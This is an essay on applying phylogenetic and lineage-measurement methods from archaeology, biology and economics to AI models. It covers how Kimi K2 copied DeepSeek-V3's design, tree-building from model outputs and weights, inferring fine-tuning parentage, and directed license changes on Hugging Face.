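# What quantitative studies of technological lineages imply for forecasting AI

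## What it means to study a technology as a line of descent

Quantitative studies of technological lineages treat artifacts as descendants of earlier artifacts and measure how they change. Someone who builds a new engine, musical instrument or computer program usually takes an existing one, keeps most of it and alters some parts, and the next builder does the same to the result. Archaeologists, biologists and economists have measured which artifacts descend from which, how inventors combine old components, how fast costs fall and how new products spread. Their methods are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI developers also copy and alter one another's work, and often publish enough detail for outsiders to see what they copied. Treating AI this way is useful only if it yields forecasts that could turn out wrong.

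Kimi K2 is a clear case of descent. It is a large language model (a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next) that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. Its design follows that of DeepSeek-V3, a rival company's model, and *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) compares the two. Both have 61 layers. In most layers of both, a router sends each piece of text to eight of many small sub-networks, known as experts. Moonshot raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads, the units that look back over earlier text, from 128 to 64. It also cut the layers without experts from three to one and dropped a rule that sorted experts into groups. Shaowei Liu, a Moonshot engineer, explained the copying in a post on the Chinese site Zhihu. The team had tested many other architectures before training began, and the best only matched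 DeepSeek's. Moonshot was already taking risks with a new training algorithm and a larger model, and did not want to add a third. A.X K2, a later model with 688 billion parameters, also has 64 heads, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) cites Moonshot's findings as a reason for that choice.

A lineage is a series of artifacts in which makers produce later ones by copying and changing earlier ones. A phylogeny is a reconstructed family tree showing which artifacts share ancestors. Variation means that versions differ. Inheritance means that an artifact resembles the one its maker copied more than it resembles others, and selection means that makers copy some versions more than others. Evolution in this sense doesn't require a cultural equivalent of the gene. In *The Pleasures and Perils of Darwinizing Culture (with phylogenies)*, Gray, Greenhill and Ross base this point on the biologist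 Richard Lewontin's argument that any population with variation, heritability and differences in fitness will evolve, whatever the mechanism of inheritance. Fitness here means the number of descendants, so an excellent model may have low fitness if its owner keeps it secret.

People select among variants at several points. Moonshot's designers discarded most of their variants before anyone outside the company saw them, so the public record holds mainly survivors. Firms also select when they choose a model to build on. Cursor, which makes a code editor, compared three openly available models before training one further. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) shows that DeepSeek V3.2 did best on two of the three tests, but Cursor chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which led on coding knowledge and ran efficiently on Cursor's infrastructure. Independent developers also select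 which models to build on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. IBM's Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct descendants there, and only two of those had descendants of their own. Finally, buyers choose among finished products, and their choices affect what firms copy next.

### Four bodies of measurement

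Artifact phylogenetics uses methods from biology to infer a family tree from shared traits. The researcher records each artifact's traits, and a program searches for the tree that best accounts for them, for instance the one that requires the fewest changes. In *Tales of tools and trees*, Houkes discusses such a tree for seventeen classes of prehistoric spear and dart points from the southeastern United States. The tree gives an order of branching and a guess at the traits of lost ancestors. Houkes points out that it does not explain why toolmakers came to prefer one way of fixing a point to its shaft; explaining that requires a separate account of how people design, learn and imitate. Forecasters need that account even more than archaeologists do, because a tree of past designs gives no rule for predicting the next one.

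The economist W. Brian Arthur treats new technologies as combinations of existing ones, and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls whatever lies one step away from what already exists "the adjacent possible". In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) measured recombination in United States patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes that examiners assign to the technologies behind each invention's novelty. They found that 77% of patents carry two or more codes and about 60% of new patents introduce a combination not seen before, but new codes became much rarer after about 1870. The method counts a trivial patent the same as a transforming one. The codes also reflect hindsight, because the patent office reclassifies old patents when it creates a code, so a forecaster working in 1900 would not have had the same list.

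Studies of experience curves track how a technology's cost changes. An experience curve, or Wright's law, is the hypothesis that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Theodore Wright described the pattern in aircraft manufacture in 1936. If the fall is 20%, a product that cost $100 at the start costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten, when cumulative production has grown about a thousandfold. Moore's law in its general form instead holds that cost or performance changes by a constant percentage per year, however much is produced. Fitting either curve requires a unit that stays the same, which is easy to define for a solar panel but hard for an AI model whose abilities change with every release. A good fit to Wright's law also doesn't establish that production caused the fall in cost.

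Diffusion studies track how a technology spreads by measuring the share of its possible users who have adopted it at each date. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. These studies provide little information about how good the technology is, and early data barely constrain where the curve will level off. Laufer and colleagues found S-curves in the growth of the ten largest model families on Hugging Face, but they counted derived models rather than users. Such a curve can flatten because developers have moved to a newer family, even while use of the old one continues.

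### How one AI model comes from another

A model has an architecture, which is the plan of its layers and connections, and parameters or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented the making of six models in unusual detail. (K2-Horizon, Kimi K2 and A.X K2 come from three different developers. Names are a poor guide to descent.)

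Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The model starts from initial weights and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion more that were carefully chosen. Next, it trained five separate versions, each specialized in one field, such as search or scientific reasoning. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training favors the successful ones. The team then merged the versions by combining their weights into one set, which took a few minutes and kept most of what each version had gained. Finally, it fine-tuned the model by training it further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples.

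A model trained from scratch is a base model. A derivative is a model made from it by fine-tuning, merging or compression. Compression often means storing the weights at lower precision. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so it passes on behavior without copying weights. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) covers two forms of distillation. The student can imitate its teachers' recorded answers, or it can write its own answers and learn from how the teachers score them.

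Weights and designs therefore descend separately. For three of its models, the K2 Team took the depth, width and arrangement of attention heads from Alibaba's Qwen3 models of similar size, then trained its own weights from scratch. Kimi K2 likewise has a design based on DeepSeek-V3's and newly trained weights. Each of these models starts a new line of weights but continues an existing line of designs, so a forecaster who says that one model descended from another has to specify whether this refers to weights or design. Developers also borrow features from other lines instead of inheriting them from a parent design, which is called horizontal transfer. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro of November 2026 keeps 69 of Kimi K3's 93 attention layers and replaces the other 24 with a form of attention that DeepSeek developed, as Raschka describes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

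Even when descent is traced through weights, models do not always form a tidy tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree as having one pretrained root and exactly one parent for every other model, and assumes that no intermediate model is missing. Merging breaks the one-parent rule; the K2 Team's largest model has five parents. Secrecy breaks the assumption that no model is missing. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2, on 19 March 2026, did not identify Kimi as the starting point, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. Its successor, Composer 2.5, is a sibling rather than the child its number suggests, because Cursor trained it from the weights of Kimi K2.5 again, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains.

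### The objection from foresight

Critics of the whole approach object that engineers foresee results, borrow from anywhere and can scrap a design to start over, so methods made for blind mutation and parental inheritance must misdescribe their work. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that biological lineages almost never rejoin once they separate, while an artisan needs only minutes with another culture's wheel or snowshoe to borrow the idea.

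The usual answer is that the statistical methods require only copying with modification. A tree-building program works from a table of traits and doesn't use the motives of whoever changed them. Gray and colleagues add that Gould was wrong about the biology. An analysis of 190 genomes of bacteria and similar organisms suggests that horizontal transfer has affected at least two-thirds of more than 57,000 gene families, and biologists cope with that. As for foresight, Blute and Jordan (2018) argue in *The Evolutionary Approach to History* that cultural innovations are random in the limited sense that inventors do not, on the whole, produce changes biased toward the ones that will spread.

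Moonshot's experience fits that claim only in part. Its engineers could not tell in advance which new architectures would beat DeepSeek's, and as it turned out none did. But the increase to 384 experts was no blind guess. Small experiments had shown that, with the computation per token held fixed, adding experts kept lowering the model's error, and Moonshot moved in the direction the experiments indicated. Laufer and colleagues found signs of direction on a larger scale. In their data, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, which is hard to explain if changes are random and independent. (The traits they compared were labels such as license, language and task, not abilities.)

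So the reply works for establishing who copied whom, unless borrowing is so heavy that no tree fits. It works less well for forecasting. If developers can see which direction leads to improvement, a model of random steps will get the speed and direction of change wrong, even if its family tree is accurate. Borrowing is also likely to be common in AI. Gray and colleagues discuss a history of the cornet, the brass instrument, that needed 11 horizontal transfers alongside 23 splits. They doubt that cornets are a good guide to culture in general, since ancient rituals are probably passed down more strictly. That may be true of rituals, but commercial AI, where rivals read each other's technical reports, looks much more like the cornet trade.

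### What counts as a testable prediction

Forecasts about AI have four different targets, and success with one seldom carries over to another.

Capability level is what the best systems can do. Forecasters track it with a capability series, a measure recorded over time on one scale. They check the series for discontinuities and hyperbolic growth. A discontinuity is a single step worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time, so the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Cost is the price of making or running a system of a given ability. Adoption is who uses the system and how much.

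Design is the set of features that models have. Researchers ask whether a dominant design emerges, which is a form that most makers adopt and after which variety falls. They also ask whether lock-in follows, where a design persists because switching is difficult, whether or not a better one exists. Separate lineages can also arrive at the same feature independently, which is called convergence. Copying is easily mistaken for it.

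A single change can move the targets in different directions. The Kimi Team estimated that going from 64 to 128 attention heads would have lowered the model's error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, while increasing the computation needed to run it on very long texts by 83%. Moonshot kept 64 heads, giving up a little capability to save a lot of computation, and neither figure measures adoption.

For any of these targets, a testable prediction specifies a measurable outcome, a date, and the results that would count as failure, and it differs from what a null model predicts. A null model is the simplest rival explanation, such as that last year's rate of improvement will continue or that a company's next design will repeat its previous one. Forecasters most easily neglect the requirement that the two predictions differ. Suppose a theory gives an outcome a probability of 0.9, and the outcome occurs. The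 odds in favor of the theory over the null model rise ninefold if the null model gave the outcome a probability of 0.1, but do not change if it also gave 0.9. Forecasters who do not want to wait for the date can run a hindcast, which is a forecast made only from data up to some earlier date and checked against what happened next. A hindcast must also differ from what the null model predicts.

A careful prediction from 2026 still misses two parts of this standard, the date and the difference from a null model. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI models are settling on a mixture of two kinds of layer. Summary layers carry a running summary of the text and need less computation, while full-attention layers can look up any earlier word exactly. Alibaba previewed its model Qwen3.8-Max on 19 July 2026 without revealing the layout. Before the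 layout was revealed, Chen and colleagues predicted that full-attention layers would make up between one-twelfth and one-quarter of the total (with a small allowance for rounding), most likely about one-quarter. They also said which disclosures would count against them, but they set no date for the test, which would be settled whenever Alibaba published the layout. Qwen's model card later listed 92 layers in 23 blocks, each with three summary layers and one full-attention layer, so the share was exactly one-quarter.

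But Alibaba's earlier models of this type, Qwen3-Next and the Qwen3.5 family, already used full attention in exactly one-quarter of their layers, as Chen and colleagues note. Assuming that the company would repeat itself therefore gives the same figure without any theory of convergence. A more informative test would be to pick a developer whose last model used full attention in every layer, and predict that its next one will drop to a quarter or less by a stated date. The null model predicts no change in that case, so at least one of the two predictions must be wrong.

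## Reconstructing the family tree of a technology

A prediction based on descent needs a record of what descended from what. Some makers publish one, as Moonshot did when it compared Kimi K2 with DeepSeek-V3. More often, the researcher has to infer it from the artifacts. *Phylomemetics* (Howe and Windram, 2011) describes how to do this for medieval manuscripts. A scribe who copied a text usually copied the previous scribe's mistakes too, so two manuscripts with the same odd mistake probably go back to the copy in which it first appeared.

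The researcher begins by choosing the units of the tree. For manuscripts, these are the surviving copies. For AI, the unit could be a set of weights, a design, or a product that keeps its name while the company replaces the model behind it. Each can have a different tree, as Kimi K2's weights and design do.

The researcher next makes a table of traits, with a row for each artifact. For a text, each word can be a trait. For the Baltic psaltery, a plucked string instrument, Ilya Tëmkin and the paleontologist Niles Eldredge recorded traits such as the ornament, the shape of the sound-hole and whether there was a hole for the player's hand. Ideally, each trait can change without the others. If two traits always change together, the researcher counts one event twice, which can be enough to produce the wrong tree.

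### A parsimony count

Parsimony is the rule of preferring the tree that needs the fewest changes. In a hypothetical example with four hand pumps, the makers of A and B both started from one older pump, and the makers of C and D both started from another. A and B inherited a double handle. A's maker added wheels, C's maker added a gauge, and D's maker added a filter. C's maker also introduced a steel valve, which B's maker copied.

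Four designs can form only three trees, one for each way of sorting them into two pairs. The last three columns of the table show how many changes each tree needs.

| Trait | A | B | C | D | A with B, C with D (true) | B with C, A with D | A with C, B with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double handle | yes | yes | no | no | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wheels | yes | no | no | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gauge | no | no | yes | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
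| Filter | no | no | no | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steel valve | no | yes | yes | no | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | | | | 6 | 6 | 7 |

If A and B form a pair, a single change in their common ancestor explains the double handle; otherwise the handle must have changed twice. The wheels, gauge and filter each appear on only one pump and require one change on any tree, so they don't help us choose between trees.

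Without the valve, the true tree requires four changes, and a false tree that pairs B with C requires five. With the valve, the two trees tie at six. If the researcher lists the valve's material and shape as separate traits, the false tree requires only seven changes and the true tree eight, so the researcher would choose the false tree. The error comes from counting the two traits as separate pieces of evidence when B's maker copied both at once.

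Ten designs can be arranged in 2,027,025 unrooted trees, so programs for larger problems usually search for a good tree instead of trying them all. An unrooted tree shows which designs are close to each other but not where the history began. To find the starting point, researchers usually add an outgroup, an artifact that they know branched off earlier than the rest.

### Distances and probabilities

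Neighbor-joining starts from a distance between each pair of artifacts, such as the number of traits on which they differ. It finds two artifacts that are close to each other compared with their distance from everything else, joins them at a branching point, treats the pair as one item and repeats. The method is fast enough for hundreds of AI models, but it produces a tree from any table of distances, even one that no tree fits.

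Bayesian methods start from a model of how often traits appear and disappear. The program calculates how probable the observed traits would be on a given tree, then samples thousands of trees, drawing better-supported ones more often. If B pairs with A in 60% of the sampled trees and with C in 35%, the researcher can report those percentages. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* recommends probability-based methods because they quantify this uncertainty.

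Most such models allow inheritance only from a parent. *Can Bayesian phylogeography reconstruct migrations and expansions in linguistic evolution?* cites simulations suggesting that moderate borrowing does little harm to Bayesian trees of languages. Foster and Evans (2019), in *Promiscuous Inventions*, accept that result but doubt that it applies to modern technology, where they expect inventions with several parents to be common. Their example is the Bessemer process for making steel, which drew on pig iron, oxidation and eventually limestone linings for the vessel. A program that can assign only one parent to the process will select one of these and treat the rest as noise.

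### Testing whether a tree fits

The delta score measures how far a set of distances departs from a tree, using four artifacts at a time. *Spatial Structure of Evolutionary Models of Dialects in Contact* gives the formula. Four artifacts can be split into two pairs in three ways, and for each split the researcher adds the distances within the two pairs. If the distances fit a tree perfectly, the two largest sums are equal. The score is the gap between the largest and middle sums divided by the gap between the largest and smallest, so it ranges from 0 for a perfect tree to 1. A dataset's score is the average over all sets of four.

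For the pumps without the valve, the sums are 3, 5 and 5, so the score is 0. With the valve, the sums become 5, 5 and 7, and the score rises to 1. Real data give less extreme scores. *Investigating Cultural Evolution Using Phylogenetic Analysis* reports scores between 0.31 and 0.37 for thirty weaving traditions, most of them in Southeast Asia. No known statistical test compares one delta score with another, so it is hard to say whether these scores are good.

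The retention index measures how well the traits fit a finished parsimony tree. It is 1 if no trait had to arise more than once and 0 if the traits fit as badly as they could. The pumps' traits need five changes at best and seven at worst. The true tree needs six, so its index is one-half. Researchers also use the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws traits at random from the table, allowing repeats, builds a tree from each draw, and counts how often each group reappears. A group that depends on one or two traits will often be missing from the new trees.

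*African harps as units of cultural evolution* lists several reasons a tree might fit poorly: borrowing, a return to an earlier form, similar materials or musical styles, independent invention and coding errors. A parsimony program can't distinguish between them. A good fit is more informative, and trees fit several crafts well. Howe and Windram describe work by Jamshid Tehrani and Mark Collard on the textiles of Iranian tribes, in which weaving techniques and decorative motifs supported much the same groupings. Foster and Evans report that, judged by the retention index, trees fit cultural data about as well as biological data. But they add that differences of language and limited contact keep craft traditions apart, and that such barriers are unlikely to separate engineers similarly.

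### Handaxes, psalteries and cornets

The cleanest test of these methods is to apply them to a history the researcher already knows. In *Copying error, evolution, and phylogenetic signal in artifactual traditions*, Schillinger, Mesoudi and Lycett created such a history using handaxes carved from florist's foam. They first asked sixty volunteers to copy a foam handaxe in twenty minutes, half of them with a plastic table knife and half with a metal vegetable peeler. Across 42 shape measurements, the knife users made larger errors, averaging 0.137 against 0.121 for the peeler users.

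They then recruited thirty more people and split them into two chains of fifteen, one for each tool. The first person in each chain copied the original handaxe, and everyone after that copied the previous person's copy. They gave a parsimony program the measurements but not the order of copying. It misplaced six handaxes from the knife chain and four from the peeler chain. The retention index was 0.66 for the knife and 0.81 for the peeler, and average bootstrap support was 43.8% for the knife and 77.1% for the peeler.

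More accurate copying thus made the history easier to recover, but only up to a point. The program made most of its mistakes in the peeler chain at the start, where the copies were so accurate that they barely differed. Each tool had only one chain, so a few clumsy participants could account for some of the difference between the tools. The experiment is also a limited guide to real technologies because neither chain branched and participants couldn't borrow from the other chain.

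In the psaltery study, borrowing was possible but seems to have been limited. Tëmkin and Eldredge's tree grouped the Slavic and Finnic instruments together, with the Baltic ones branching off earlier. The Slavic languages, however, are closer to Baltic than to Finnic, so Tëmkin and Eldredge concluded that instrument makers had learned more from their neighbors than from people who spoke related languages. Some traits fitted the tree poorly, which suggests exchange between groups or independent invention.

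The root of that tree is less certain. In *A Conceptual Network-Based Approach to Inferring the Cultural Evolutionary History*, Veloz, Tëmkin and Gabora (2012) note that the earlier analysis didn't settle which group was closest to the oldest instruments, from medieval Novgorod. They compared fifteen psalteries using 80 physical attributes and 20 symbolic ones, such as links to ritual. With equal weights, the Novgorod instruments were most similar to Baltic ones. When the symbolic attributes had three-quarters of the weight, they were most similar to Finnic ones. Veloz and colleagues prefer the second result because archaeologists think that many Finnic people lived in medieval Novgorod. They may be right, but their evidence is archaeological, and the similarity graph alone can't show which weighting is correct.

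Cornets fit a tree much less well, because makers borrowed freely from one another and revived old features. Around 1855 the Parisian maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell from the right of the valves to the left, which gave the player a better grip. British makers copied the change almost at once, and by the 1860s makers were also applying it to cheaper cornets that still had an older kind of valve. The "shepherd's crook", a deep bend in the tubing, nearly disappeared around 1900 but is back in production today. A species' genes are lost when it goes extinct, but, as Foster and Evans point out, an abandoned technology leaves objects and drawings that someone can copy a century later. A parsimony program would either count the revived bend as a second invention or group the modern instrument with the Victorian ones.

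*Cornets* (2013) describes how Eldredge abandoned the tree for a network. His first version, based on 17 traits of 36 cornets, looked like a bush, with the same innovations appearing on many branches. The version he and Tëmkin published in 2007 was a network of 39 cornets. They built one tree by neighbor-joining and others by parsimony, and used a separate program to suggest links between branches. They drew those links on the neighbor-joining tree and kept only those supported by at least one trait in the shortest parsimony trees. *Cornets* expresses doubt that anyone else could repeat this procedure. According to Howe and Windram, the traits alone did not give a clear result, and Tëmkin and Eldredge had to draw on what historians already knew.

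### Trees built from what models write

For AI models, the traits can come from the text they produce. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a distance from population genetics. A gene can have several variants, called alleles, and two populations are close if the same alleles are common in both. Yax and colleagues treat each model as a population. A context, which is a piece of unfinished text, plays the part of a gene, and the token that the model writes next plays the part of an allele. They give every model the same contexts many times over and record how often each token follows. The similarity S and distance D between two models are

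S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √( Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)² )

D = −log S

where P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's continuations of context g that begin with token a, P₂(a|g) is the same for the second model, and each sum runs over all contexts and tokens. Suppose there is one context, which the first model continues with "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20%, while the second is evenly split. The top of the fraction is 0.5 and the bottom about 0.583, so S is about 0.86 and D about 0.15. Two models with identical habits have a distance of 0.

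The contexts have to be chosen carefully, because some don't help distinguish models. Nearly every model continues "May the force be with" in the same way, for example. Yax and colleagues cut lines from recent mathematics and programming datasets at a random point, and found that 128 contexts with 32 continuations each gave a good balance between accuracy and the amount of sampling required. For models that divide text into tokens differently, they compared the first four characters instead of the first token.

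They applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and neighbor-joining grouped most of them with their own families. A sharper test used models derived from Mistral 7B whose developers had disclosed the parentage. Five of these had no descendants in the set, and the program recovered their tree exactly from the mathematics contexts. Five models have 105 possible rooted trees, so the match is unlikely to be luck, though it covers only one small family. With the programming contexts, the program recovered the branches but misplaced the root.

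Neighbor-joining also puts every model at the tip of a branch. This is rarely a problem for biologists, because the common ancestors of living species are extinct. But Mistral 7B can still be downloaded, and the program draws it as a cousin of its own descendants. The tree therefore shows how closely models are related, and readers need other sources to learn which came first. The distances also carry some information about ability. Yax and colleagues used them to predict scores on standard tests for model families left out of the fitting, and explained about half of the variation. Those models already existed, so the result doesn't show that distances can forecast the abilities of future models.

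A larger survey, *One Token Is Enough* (2026), suggests that close relationships are easier to recover than the overall shape of the tree. It compares models by the distribution of a single token of output. Among 163 models with at least one relative in the set, the nearest neighbor belonged to the same documented family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. But cutting the whole tree into 19 groups gave almost no match with the documented families, scoring 0.023 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random grouping would give, partly because of a catch-all category of 17 unrelated models. The tree still reproduced the measured distances well, with a correlation of 0.886, so a tree can fit the distances without recovering the history.

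Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compare whole answers instead of first tokens. They gave 305 open models the same 600 prompts, 100 from each of six public test sets. A separate program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that "holiday" and "vacation" got similar lists. They joined each model's lists end to end and shortened the result by multiplying it by a fixed table of random numbers. This random projection provably preserves, approximately, the distances among a limited set of points. The shortened list is the model's "DNA", and the straight-line distance between two of them measures how differently the models behave.

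Neighbor-joining on these distances gave a tree that broadly follows the order in which the models appeared, although Wu and colleagues gave the algorithm no release dates. Encoder-decoder models such as Flan-T5, in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output, sit towards one end. Decoder-only models such as Llama and Qwen, which use one stack of layers for both, come later. The tree also progresses from 2023 models to 2025 models and from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

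This is an impressive result for a method that uses only answers, but the direction of time depends on how Wu and colleagues placed the root. They put it at the midpoint of the longest path through the tree, which is reliable if all branches change at roughly the same speed. But they also conclude from the branch lengths that Qwen and Gemma evolved faster than Llama, and if so, the root could be in the wrong place. One of their experiments gives another reason to distrust speeds read from the tree, because it shows that distance is evidently a poor measure of time. Fine-tuning a Llama 3 model on 10 examples moved its DNA by 0.69, and 10,000 examples moved it by only 0.80.

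### Inferring who fine-tuned whom

The distance from A to B is the same as from B to A, so it can't show which is the parent. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa and colleagues infer the direction of descent from a side effect of training. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to the training examples, and a child of that model keeps much of the rise because it starts with its parent's weights.

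Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation. The final model is better than its parent at translation only, but better than the base model at both tasks. If the comparison runs from child to parent, the probabilities fall. For each possible parent and child, Ogawa and colleagues take the largest rise on any task and subtract the second-largest rise or the size of the largest fall, whichever is greater. With invented rises of 0.8 for translation and 0.6 for mathematics, the true parent scores 0.8 and the base model only 0.2. An algorithm then picks the tree with the highest total score.

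The researchers tested the method on 25 trees of seven or nine models that they had trained themselves. With the actual training examples, it identified the correct parent for 74% of models. Accuracy fell to 56% with other examples of the same tasks, which are all an outsider would usually have. Under the same conditions, simply comparing the models' outputs for similarity was 51% accurate when the researchers specified the root model. A random guess in a seven-model tree would be right about 17% of the time.

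The main method assumes that the root and the full list of fine-tuning tasks are known and that no intermediate model is missing. The last assumption may be the hardest to meet outside a laboratory. The algorithm assigns every model except the root a parent from the set. If the real parent is absent, it will assign a grandparent, a sibling or some other model instead, and the output will look just like a correct answer. A low score might signal the error, but the reported tests don't cover that case.

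### Merging, distillation, shared data and secrecy

None of these tree-building methods can handle merging. Neighbor-joining will attach a merged model near one of its parents or somewhere between them, while Ogawa and colleagues leave merging out. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes a method that returns a set of likely ancestors, and provides a test collection of 455 models grouped by how many true ancestors each has. Foster and Evans let every invention draw its features from any number of earlier ones. This greatly increases the number of possible histories, so such a method needs more evidence to choose among them.

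Distillation causes a different problem. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's outputs sit close to other Qwen models. That placement is correct for the weights, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek was the teacher. With more distillation, the student might move towards its teacher instead, and the tree would then be wrong about where the weights came from. In the fine-tuning method, a teacher's answers would presumably look like one more task. None of these trees has separate branches for inherited weights and learned behavior.

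Unrelated models can look related if they were trained on similar data. The *PhyloLM* tree mixes together OPT, Pythia and Falcon, three families from different developers. Yax and colleagues point out that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were trained on versions of the same collection of web pages. Comparing weights should avoid most of this confusion, because training runs that start from different random weights normally end with different weights, even on the same text. *Spanner* (2026) offers a distance based on weights alone that works across different architectures. But comparing weights can't reveal a copied design, and researchers can only compare weights that developers release.

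The leading labs mostly don't release their models' weights. Outsiders reach those models through chat services, which add hidden text to every prompt, so two models given the same prompt may be continuing different text. Yax and colleagues therefore analyzed 31 of their 45 closed models separately. Wu and colleagues were able to remove the added chat formatting from their open models, and their accuracy rose by one to three percentage points. The fine-tuning method requires the probability a model assigns to text the researcher supplies, which a chat service may not provide. And if a lab builds its public model from an internal one, the parent is missing from outsiders' data. The family tree of the most capable systems is therefore largely guesswork unless their developers describe it.

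### Checking against known parents

Many developers on Hugging Face name the model they started from, so researchers can check inferred relationships against these records. Wu and colleagues took 83 related pairs from the records and added 83 random pairs, which they assumed to be unrelated. They trained a classifier on four-fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. In the main comparison, the classifier's three versions were right 92% to 93% of the time, against 74% for a classifier using *PhyloLM* distances. A null model that treats two models as related if the same organization released them was right 59% of the time.

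So the distances carry information about descent. The test was fairly easy, though. Each round had only about 33 pairs, and two models picked at random usually have little in common. Telling a child from an unrelated model trained on the same web pages would be much harder. Wu and colleagues also suggest that some of the classifier's false alarms are real relationships that nobody recorded. Some may well be, since the records are voluntary and Hugging Face doesn't verify them. But if the classifier's errors are counted as discoveries, the test can't show that it is wrong, so each such case needs outside evidence. The developers of Vicuna and Orca 2 provided some by saying that they had started from Llama. They didn't say which version, but the DNA distances point to a plain version for Vicuna and a chat version for Orca 2.

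*Spanner* counts 3,265,679 models on Hugging Face on 23 November 2026. The test collection of 455 excludes every model without a stated parent and every model above three billion parameters. Accuracy on small, well-documented models may not hold for a large model whose maker doesn't disclose its parent, as Cursor at first did not with Composer 2.

Scholars of manuscripts have a stricter test. Volunteers copy a text in an order that the organizers keep secret, and an analyst has to work out the order from the copies. Howe and Windram report that the results generally agree with the true history. Ogawa and colleagues' 25 trees are a first step toward a similar test for AI, but they contain no merged models, no distillation from a second family and no missing parents. A harder test would include all three and hide the answers from the analyst.

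Until someone does that, a forecaster should start with documents and use inferred trees to fill the gaps. Foster and Evans make a similar case for technology in general, where patents and publications leave a far better record than fossils do. Dates can rule out many candidate ancestors, because a model can't descend from one that didn't yet exist. The comparison should use the dates when training finished, but most developers publish only release dates.

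## Measuring what AI models inherit, and correcting for relatedness

Records of parentage also let researchers measure what a child model keeps from its parent. Laufer and colleagues did this in August 2025 with their snapshot of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They took each model's traits from its metadata, which includes labels for license, language, task and software library. About two-thirds of the models also have a model card, a page of text where the developer describes the model.

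Laufer and colleagues compared models by counting the terms in each one's metadata and giving rare terms more weight, so two models that share an unusual dataset count as more alike than two that share only the label "English". They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two models' lists of weighted counts, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have no term in common. They also tried unweighted counts and a measure based on character-by-character edits, and applied all three measures to model cards. The six combinations showed the same general patterns.

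The comparison covers 191,072 cases of fine-tuning and excludes merged and compressed models. Members of a family were much more alike than models picked at random. Similarity fell with the number of generations between two models, and mostly also with the length of the path between them on the tree. But siblings were on average more alike than parent and child, which doesn't fit ordinary inheritance.

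### Why siblings point to directed change

Occasional random copying errors would not produce that pattern. Suppose a trait has two possible values, and each child independently changes its parent's value 15% of the time. A child then matches its parent 85% of the time. Two siblings match only if both kept the value or both changed it, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. If each child instead changes the value 80% of the time, a child matches its parent only 20% of the time, but two siblings match 68% of the time.

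The same reasoning works for any number of values. If pᵥ is the share of children with value v, two siblings match at the rate Σpᵥ², which can't exceed the largest pᵥ. So siblings can match each other more often than they match their parent only if some new value is more common among the children than the parent's value. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation is frequent and directed, meaning that children of the same parent tend to depart from it in similar ways.

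Part of the effect may come from how models are labeled and counted. On Hugging Face, a fine-tuned model usually has a label that names its parent. Siblings share that label and the parent lacks it, so unless the comparison leaves the label out, siblings would look alike even if nothing else had changed. Popular parents also dominate the average, because a model with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs of siblings. Changes in individual traits are better evidence of direction, since they don't depend on that label.

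Licenses are the clearest case. Laufer and colleagues compared the licenses of parent and child models across 320,065 links and found a change in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. For each pair of licenses, they recorded which direction of change was more common, then looked for the order of the 20 most common licenses that best fit these directions. The best order accounts for 132 of the 140 directions and 84% of the individual changes. Google's Gemma license and several of Meta's Llama licenses, which restrict how people may use a model, come early. Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use, comes later, as do several copyleft licenses, which require people who share a modified version to keep the same terms.

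Some of this relabeling probably breaks the original terms. Gemma's license requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same agreement, yet developers most often replace it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such condition. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. But carelessness or a default setting in upload software would also produce the same labels.

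They also say that an order could capture only about half of the changes if the changes were random. That figure is too low, because they chose the order to fit the same data. With three licenses and a random direction between each pair, the best order captures 92% of the directions on average. The advantage from fitting the order shrinks quickly as the number of licenses grows, however, and 132 out of 140 is far beyond chance.

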